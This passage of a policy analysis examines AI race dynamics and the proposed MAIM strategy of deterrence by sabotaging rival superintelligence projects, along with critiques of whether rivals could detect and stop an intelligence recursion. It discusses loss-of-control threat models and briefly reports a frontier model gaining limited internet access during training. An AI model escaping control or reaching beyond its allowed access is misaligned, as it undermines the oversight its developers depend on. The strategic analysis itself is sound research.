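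With the payoffs corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But this inference depends heavily on the payoffs they chose for illustration. If racing while its rival holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

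Another of their examples shows how a government could choose to race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. A Chinese superintelligence would either escape control or put the United States at China's mercy, and a government that cares only about its own survival considers these equally bad. It will build the AI, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if a Chinese project were as likely to escape control as an American one, American restraint would reduce humanity's overall risk of losing control from 10 percent to 2 percent.

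In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly contrast Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million with the "double-digit risk of losing control" that officials in an AI race might tolerate. Even 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The difference lies partly in how people rank defeat. "Better dead than Red" corresponds to an e of 1 or more in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Compton's e was close to zero, because he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He could also compare his limit with a calculation from physics. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control of AI as confidently, so an official under pressure can choose an estimate low enough to justify continuing.

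The trap applies only to people who hold all of its assumptions. Someone who agrees with Fearon that AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence has less reason to fear a race or to join one. Aschenbrenner agrees that most of the dangers are real and hopes to use the American lead to manage them. A government might also believe that its own engineers can control an AI that would escape from anyone else, though a government that wanted to race would have a motive to believe this.

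Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a race would erode safety by leaving less time for alignment research and diverting people and money from it. Secrecy would make public debate harder, and the United States and China would find it difficult to work together on safety. More competitors also make a race more dangerous, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. For example, if ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs probably lacked the computing power to compete with today's leading companies, but better algorithms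 could lower that barrier.

None of this shows how dangerous AI would be without a race. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is a sign of serious concern, but it reflects researchers' opinions rather than a measurement. If alignment turns out to be easy, a race may do little harm, and if it is nearly impossible, even careful developers will fail. Racing matters most if alignment is hard but achievable, because extra time and effort could then determine whether developers succeed.

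### Is anyone racing?

The leading companies are clearly racing. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a statement that Mok (2026) reproduces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days later, Coxon's former boss, Amodei (2026), expressed some of the same concern more diplomatically in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and called for companies to slow down. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

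It is less clear whether the United States and China are racing. AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, writes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to achieve lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues think that some of these people sincerely believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have something to gain from it. In August 2026, for instance, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation have overstated foreign dangers before. But a lobbyist's motives do not make a claim false, so the evidence about China has to be judged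 separately.

The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which suggests they are not seeking a monopoly. Alibaba does plan to reach superintelligence, but a company's plan is not a national program. A secret government project might leave no public trace, so the lack of visible evidence for one is only moderately reassuring.

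American officials talk much more openly about winning. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He allowed for some guardrails but named none, blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Soon afterwards he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). His government's export policy has been less consistent than his speeches, with changing rules on chip sales.

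In a coordination game, a side's beliefs about its rival can matter more than the rival's intentions. If American leaders wrongly conclude that China is racing, they will have a reason to race, and China will then have one too. Even a proposal to slow down can look hostile. Amodei's essay proposing a slowdown also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and China's commerce ministry attacked the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). To Beijing, Amodei was asking American companies to slow down only after making sure that China could not catch up.

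### Has competition made developers less careful?

The clearest sign that rivalry reduces caution is that people cite rivalry to argue against rules. Trump answered a question about regulating AI by talking about the lead over China, and his administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. It is hard to tell how much competition changed the government's policy, because nobody can observe what it would have done without a rival. Some officials might oppose regulation anyway and use China as a justification.

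Companies have written the same reasoning into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. The case for such clauses is reasonable, because one company's restraint achieves little if others release equally dangerous systems. But they let the least careful competitor lower the standard for the rest, much as the race models predict.

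Amodei once hoped that competition could make AI safer. In his September essay, he says that Anthropic tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety as well as performance. He now thinks that investing in safety is not enough and that the pace itself has to slow. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), these include outside audits, evaluators with the same access as an employee, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. However, Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies such as Anthropic.

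There is also evidence that companies can interrupt their most valuable work despite competitive pressure. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. When frontier training resumed, it had no live internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both pauses were short, however, and a company that is months ahead of most rivals can lose two weeks and still lead them, so a six-month pause would be a much better test.

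The White House has persuaded competitors to accept some of the same obligations. On September 29, American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, despite the name, cover AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Shared obligations make being careful less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company's American rivals take on the same expenses. But Chinese developers have not signed, and the American companies have yet to show that they will keep promises nobody can enforce.

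The Chinese company Moonshot has provided one of the better examples of caution. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, even though this weakened the model in a highly competitive market. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 percent, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot has also published the weights, so others can try to train the missing skills back in.

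## How is deterrence by sabotage supposed to work?

In several of the race models, a government races even though it would prefer to hold back, because it expects its rival to race. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to solve this problem without relying on trust. If a government expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt it makes to build superintelligence, it has little reason to try, even if it doubts that they will hold back.

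### From a threat to a deterrent

The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence endangers rival states whether its builder keeps control of it or loses it. This premise is summarized in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that Hendrycks directs. Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even America's allies would worry, because a system that escaped would threaten them too.

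A state in this position has a reason to act before the project succeeds. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece that accompanied the original paper in March 2025, describes a scenario in which China nears superintelligence first. Washington might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of winning the race himself, would probably do the same to an American project. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt has described a competitor only six months behind the United States that would have to consider bombing American data centers to avoid falling permanently behind.

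Hendrycks and colleagues argue that disrupting such a project is much easier than protecting it. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in huge buildings, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. A government could bury its data center, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be very difficult. Rivals could interfere during the years of construction, and burying the data center would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most labs had remarkably lax security in 2025, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

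Secrecy would not solve the problem either. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), an interview for the Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks says that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished.

Finally, a government that foresees all of this should decide not to start. A simple example shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a bid for superintelligence costs 10, success is worth 100, and only sabotage can make the project fail. If a sabotaged state loses only the 10 it spent, the bid is worth making unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 percent. If success is worth only 20, that threshold falls to 50 percent.

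This is awkward for the theory, because it assumes that superintelligence could bring total power. A larger prize gives rivals more reason to attack, but it also gives the leader more reason to gamble. Deterrence is stronger if several rivals may attempt sabotage. If three of them each had an independent 60 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 94 percent of the time. Their chances would not be independent, though, since good defenses would hinder all of them. Rivals can also threaten other losses. If sabotage came with further damage worth 100, a 45 percent chance of it would be enough to deter the bid.

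MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, with some punishment in reserve. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that denial alone gives a determined state little reason to stop, because giving up its program leaves it about as badly off as losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against such a state, because it would have to spend money on defenses instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones, especially an intelligence recursion. These benefits are real, but they would only slow down the bid for dominance that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

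### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder, from the least hostile to the most:

| Step | What the rival does | What the target is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the project and the people who run it | Nothing, if the spying succeeds |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to slow or spoil the work, or steals the AI system | Disappointing results with no obvious cause |
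| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts data centers or their power supply | An obvious attack, though perhaps not who launched it |
| Physical strike | Attacks data centers or power plants with weapons | Destruction, and probably the attacker's identity |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI | A conflict that is no longer only about AI |

The authors hope that states can stay on the lower steps of escalation. They want governments to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks, so that missile strikes and inaction are never the only options. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that interfered with Iran's uranium enrichment. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would be "pretty needless".

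However, the least provocative attacks may also deter the least. Large training runs often disappoint their developers, so sabotage may look like an ordinary failure. The saboteur gains time, but the target's government learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate and may try again. To discourage the next attempt, a state has to reveal some of what it can do, and the target can then fix the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by asking states to publicize their general readiness to sabotage, even if they keep particular operations secret.

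The lower steps may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also learned to resist cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks says in the same interview that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to mutual assured destruction (MAD), and that the two have many differences. The most important is that MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, while MAD threatens a state with retaliation after it attacks.

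| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that may soon bring dominance or escape control |
| What the other side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the project, and more if that fails |
| What the other side needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to reach the project before it succeeds |
| How long it has to last | As long as states have large nuclear arsenals | Some years |

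Hendrycks and Khoja say that, because of this difference in timing, MAIM requires neither attribution (knowing who attacked) nor a secure second strike. A government that expects its AI project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, even if it would never learn who was responsible. And because the saboteur moves first, its weapons don't have to survive an attack before it uses them.

Attribution and retaliation still matter. A government that cannot identify a saboteur may blame the wrong country. A saboteur also has to worry about revenge, and the great powers' nuclear arsenals presumably discourage the most extreme kinds. Hendrycks and colleagues see MAIM as a vulnerability that would exist alongside MAD, not replace it. Unlike a state relying on nuclear deterrence, a saboteur has to notice the project and stop it in time, which may be difficult.

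Hendrycks and Khoja call this kind of sabotage preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Many strategists would call it a preventive attack, because the saboteur acts before its rival has the weapon, let alone a plan to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a nearly finished superintelligence is already an imminent threat. The piece in Time confuses matters by saying the United States should make clear that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation".

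Critics often object that MAIM lacks the conditions that made MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja find most of these comparisons unhelpful. They call the parallel a teaching aid, and add that MAD itself has succeeded even when its assumptions did not fully hold. This defense is fair, but if MAIM works for different reasons than MAD, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is not evidence that MAIM will work. The original paper relied more heavily on the comparison, with a diagram that labels both standoffs "stable".

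### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The AI equivalent is an understanding that nobody will fortify data centers against sabotage. Even a rumor of fortification could make rivals think that a bid for dominance had begun.

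Hendrycks extends this advice to computer security. He told Frazier and colleagues that he does not want American labs to try to secure themselves against other great powers. Doing so would take many years and might mean removing Chinese nationals, who he says make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies. It would also make the standoff less stable, because China would find it harder to see what the labs were doing. Aschenbrenner does want the labs secured, since his plan depends on protecting the American lead.

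Governments should also make known the escalation ladder, the series of steps they might take against a dangerous AI project, so that rivals are less likely to mistake an attack on a data center for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think the exact red lines can stay somewhat ambiguous, as they are for cyberattacks on power grids, but critics doubt that vague red lines would deter anyone.

The proposal calls for building large data centers in remote places to limit the harm to civilians, much as the superpowers built missile silos far from major cities during the Cold War. The harm also depends on how the data centers get their power. Attacking a power plant is a less drastic way to stop a data center than a missile strike, but it would do much more harm if the plant also supplied a city.

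Inspections would help states tell a data center used to pursue superintelligence from one that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to let inspectors in, because a state that can show its project is harmless gives its rivals less reason to attack. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights so that countries could check that others were not hiding missile deployments.

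AI might eventually do some of the inspecting. A human inspector who examined a rival's code could learn secrets, but an AI system could examine it on site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. The authors call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both sides would still have to trust the AI system, which could be difficult if either might have tampered with it. The paper also briefly mentions joint off-switches, which would let states halt dangerous projects.

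With all of these in place, governments could find out about a project by spying or agreed inspection and stop it by sabotage or with a joint off-switch. Much of this resembles arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that only the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The original claim that MAIM brings stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations" is therefore true only of the more minimal, less stable forms.

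### The other two parts of the strategy

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. It works on governments that want to survive and can weigh the consequences of their actions. A terrorist group may do neither, so Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict what such groups can get. They call this part nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

This part of the strategy begins with chips, which governments would treat like enriched uranium. The paper reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to build AI models and their scores on standard benchmarks, so keeping chips away from a group should keep it from building the most capable systems. The Time piece recommends closely tracking where chips go, building in limits on what the most powerful ones can do, and authorizing federal agencies to shut down illegal sales. Developers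 would have to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft or leaks, and add safeguards that stop users from getting help with weapons. They would also closely monitor any AI that does AI research, which makes this the part of the strategy that deals most directly with accidental loss of control.

Hendrycks expects rival powers to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI from small hostile groups. Biological weapons are of limited use to a superpower but would let a small group threaten it, which he thinks helps explain why governments agreed to ban them. For the same reason, both the United States and China have an interest in denying such groups AI with expert knowledge of viruses. MAIM also needs this cooperation, because a clear escalation ladder does little to deter an extremist group with a large supply of chips.

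Nonproliferation is harder to combine with the advice on security, because labs would have to keep out thieves and terrorists while remaining vulnerable to Chinese and American intelligence agencies. That may be possible while governments are much better at hacking than everyone else. If AI gives small groups similar skills, they may be able to break into any lab that great powers can.

The remaining part, competitiveness, gives states other ways to become stronger. They can make their own AI chips and drones, write laws for AI agents, and limit the political turmoil that automation could cause. For the United States, the most urgent problem is its reliance on Taiwan. In March 2025 Hendrycks cited forecasts of at least a 20 percent chance that China would invade the island by the end of the decade. An invasion could wipe out the American advantage in computing power. He expects rivalry to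 continue, but wants countries to compete over chips, robots and drones instead of racing to build superintelligence.

These contests could be hard to keep apart in practice, since a country that makes more chips at home can also use them to train more powerful AI. The Time piece, which was addressed to Americans, even calls MAIM a framework to "maintain strategic advantage". Chinese readers might reasonably wonder whether MAIM is meant to prevent domination by anyone or only by China.

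### Does MAIM already exist?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance". The first half of that phrase describes the world and the second recommends a policy. They should be judged separately, because the accuracy of the description doesn't determine whether the policy is wise.

The description has only partial support. Good evidence shows that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Rivals would plausibly attack a project that seemed close to superintelligence, but no government has yet faced that choice. Deterrence also requires states to know both of these things about each other, a condition the paper itself sets. Yet in the month the paper came out, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China thought this way.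 The Time piece likewise predicted that MAIM would "become the default regime."

By September, Hendrycks and Khoja had described the default differently, as "unstructured preemption". Governments could turn this into the more stable arrangement they call MAIM. In this version, which fits the evidence better, states are already tempted to sabotage each other but still have to build the deterrent.

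The behavior of AI companies also suggests that the deterrent is weak or absent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as a red line, but they observe that most leading companies are planning for one. A year later, Jacob Coxon was still accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving AI. Governments may start issuing threats only when a fully autonomous recursion looks close, but by then it may be late to start explaining their red lines.

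Officials may not take the danger of superintelligence seriously enough to make threats. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, whatever their leaders think about superintelligence. These preparations give a government the means to sabotage an AI project, but its leaders would still have to decide to do it.

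The Center for AI Safety's political arm, its Action Fund, called the paper "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to put it into practice. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence will tempt rivals to attack with or without MAIM. They think the escalation risks that critics warn about come mostly from the race itself, and that clearer signals and inspections would reduce them. They reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that bidding for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense.

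Their defense is strongest if governments would otherwise race and sabotage each other without any rules. It is weaker if governments would not otherwise have considered sabotage, because the policy could make such attacks seem normal. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want international norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects. If superintelligence turned out to be less powerful or further away than they expect, governments would have gained little by accepting a new reason to attack each other.

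### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to ban superintelligence forever. In their conclusion, they hope countries will use the pause to grow richer from ordinary AI and that shared prosperity will ease tensions. Governments could then allow a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed way to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier this would come "much later on".

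The September restatement is more modest. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. They think the threat of sabotage would push states to make that move. Governments otherwise have little reason to hurry to accept foreign inspectors, but a state that wants to develop more advanced AI would have to reassure its rivals or risk having the project sabotaged. Agreements could start with checks on the location of chips and later add inspections of data centers.

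This brings the authors closer to supporters of a treaty than their criticism of a moratorium suggests. They mainly object to voluntary promises that nobody can check or enforce, and they end up with an agreement that inspectors can verify and states can enforce through sabotage. They want states to establish the threat of sabotage first because they doubt governments would negotiate seriously without it.

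The plan depends on the threat of sabotage leading governments to invite inspectors, but it could also lead them to hide their projects and protect them better. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments are more likely to choose openness, because fortifying a project is expensive and would confirm rivals' suspicions. That becomes less likely as the hardware for advanced AI shrinks, so states would need to have inspections working before then.

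## Could a state detect a rival's dangerous AI project and stop it in time?

A threat of sabotage is only as good as the saboteur's ability to notice a dangerous project and do something about it. David Abecassis sets out what this would take in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not sit idly by while a rival builds it, but he doubts that MAIM would hold the rival back. Drawing on the literature on deterrence, he lists seven conditions for success:

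1. Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, the threshold that is meant to trigger a response.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can explain the red line clearly to its rival.
4. The rival believes it has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
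7. The rival weighs costs and benefits when it makes decisions.

American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan meet the conditions on red lines fairly well. The US government is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but a large-scale attack on the island would be unmistakable. An AI project involves no event that so clearly crosses a red line. The conditions on red lines and means matter most at the start, because a government that cannot see a project or reach it cannot carry out a threat against it, however determined it is.

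### Can sabotage do more than delay a project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could plausibly notice interference long before training ends. They could then resume from the last good copy of the model. If saboteurs corrupted a training run and the engineers noticed three weeks later, the project would lose those three weeks plus the time it took to find the fault.

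Destroying a country's AI chips is also difficult because they are spread over many sites, vary in design and belong to different organizations. Operators who saw an attack spreading could protect the remaining chips by turning off the power. Missiles would also have to hit enough of the sites to matter. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere.

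War games give some support to this view. In the two that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He has not yet seen a game in which unrestricted spying, hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and a game's outcome also depends on what its designers assume about sabotage.

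His historical example is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. He writes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. The figure appears to come from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11.5 percent of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak. The institute's follow-up report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn covered in February 2011, put the loss at 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11 percent.

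The figure is therefore about right as a share of all the centrifuges at the plant, but Stuxnet may not have been able to reach them all. It searched for particular devices that control the speed of motors, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used them. The worst damage was in one section with 2,952 centrifuges. If all 1,000 losses occurred there, that section lost about a third of its centrifuges. Stuxnet probably caused the losses, since 1,000 in a few months was well above normal, but Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway, at a rate of up to 10 percent a year.

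The attackers may also have had a modest goal. Albright and colleagues point out that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy the whole plant quickly, but may have succeeded for a time if they wanted to break a limited number of machines without getting caught. The 11 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much damage saboteurs can do when they don't care about staying hidden.

Iran's recovery supports Abecassis better than the percentage does. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges with hundreds of new ones despite international sanctions, according to a Washington Post report summarized by Daily Alert. Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion, but production of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking. It then stayed at the higher level, though this was far below what the machines were designed to produce. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about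 three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and in April 2021 there was another explosion and a blackout, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). If these were also sabotage, the attackers thought the earlier attacks had not been enough.

An AI project may be harder to repair than a centrifuge plant. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but a company that lost billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips would depend on a fragile supply chain to replace them. A saved copy of a model is of little use without enough chips to run it. Burying the chips would be slow and very expensive, and the underground site might soon be too small, because a project that aims to stay ahead has to keep growing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that expanding such a site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively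 difficult.

These arguments make it plausible that a rival willing to destroy the largest data centers could delay a project for a long time. They give much less reason to expect a long delay from covert sabotage, which might set the project back only weeks. A saboteur can therefore gain more time by attacking more openly, but this increases the risk of war.

Whether a delay is enough depends on how far behind the saboteur is. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, not from how advanced the rival's AI is. Even stealing a model could then count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. By this standard, China could cancel out an American lead of three to ten months by delaying American projects for about as long, if its own work continued. For a country with a weak AI program, such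 as Russia, a delay would only postpone the danger. The same is true for everyone who fears losing control of AI, unless developers use the extra time to make it safer.

### A red line that developers approach gradually

To stop a project in time, a saboteur also has to know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues' main red line is an intelligence recursion, which does not include research in which AI only assists people. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a rival could respond. AI could write software on its own without crossing the line, but the same systems might soon be able to produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A rival would need extremely good information and very quick reactions to step in between those two stages.

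Developers also approach the line in small steps. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor makes a series of small gains, none of which seems worth fighting over. AI does a little more of the research each month, and a government that did not attack last month will struggle to explain why it should attack now.

A company can also get closer to a recursion without aiming for one. A model trained to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A red line that covered all such models would forbid much of the commercial progress that MAIM is supposed to allow.

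Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, such as how well it will find security flaws. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, through further tuning or software that lets it work as an agent. A model that was safely below a danger threshold when inspectors tested it in March could be above it by June without another large training run. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance, partly from stolen messages in which engineers speculate about their own work.

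### What rivals can see

Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to say that satellites can find large data centers. But the buildings look much the same whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers. Jason Ross Arnold examines this difficulty in an August 2025 AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem.

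Arnold thinks chips, data centers and computing power are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much and are harder to see. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on comparable models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. R1 showed that a rival could make an important advance without a matching increase in visible hardware, though the model did not threaten anyone's survival.

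A state would also have many sites to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing advanced models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. He expects monitoring to be easier for China, because Western labs have weak security, while Chinese labs work closely with a state that can monitor its own people with few restrictions. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives American analysts some insight into Chinese capabilities. Either government could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

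A state watching a rival's AI projects can make two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because an agency that waits for stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but misses more real threats.

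False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 12 labs, each with a 2 percent chance of starting an intelligence recursion in a given year. The agency detects 90 percent of real recursions, but each year it also wrongly suspects 10 percent of the labs that are not running one. It can expect about 0.22 correct alarms and 1.18 false ones a year, so about 84 percent of its alarms will be wrong. If it could cut the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent without missing more recursions, about 35 percent of its alarms would still be wrong. These numbers are assumptions, but the problem generally arises when analysts look for something rare.

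Inspections would make both errors less common. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it cannot monitor, and it cannot monitor the line until the threat has led to inspections. The state could instead threaten targets it can see, such as harmless data centers or sites unrelated to AI, until its rival agreed to inspections. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and notes that governments have good reason to resist blackmail.

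Deterrence may be able to start before there are any inspectors, because spies can provide some information. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to begin with what each state can do alone and to develop into international verification. A government might at first threaten only the largest projects, win limited inspections, and then define more precisely which projects it would act against. But its first threats would depend on the poorest information, so mistakes would be most likely early on.

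### Do red lines need to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer these criticisms in detail. To the worry that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, they reply that, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. There are physical reasons to expect this. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Has Begun to 'Improve Itself'. Are We Really Finished?", 2026) points out that training a large model takes months and that expanding data centers can take years. It also predicts that improvements will become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

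A state could launch an attack within months, but it might need longer to be sure that the attack was justified. If recursive self-improvement sped up a project's research tenfold and a rival took six weeks to detect this, confirm the evidence and reach a decision, the project would by then have made as much progress as it previously would have in 60 weeks. That is longer than all current estimates of the American lead over China. A government that knew this would feel pressure to act on weak evidence.

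If a red line at recursion turns out to be too late, Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections could help states enforce earlier ones with a wider margin of safety. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, but he would draw them at activities that outsiders can already monitor more easily, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. He accepts that this would hold back all advanced AI and delay some of its benefits. His approach would still be vulnerable to surprises like DeepSeek, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

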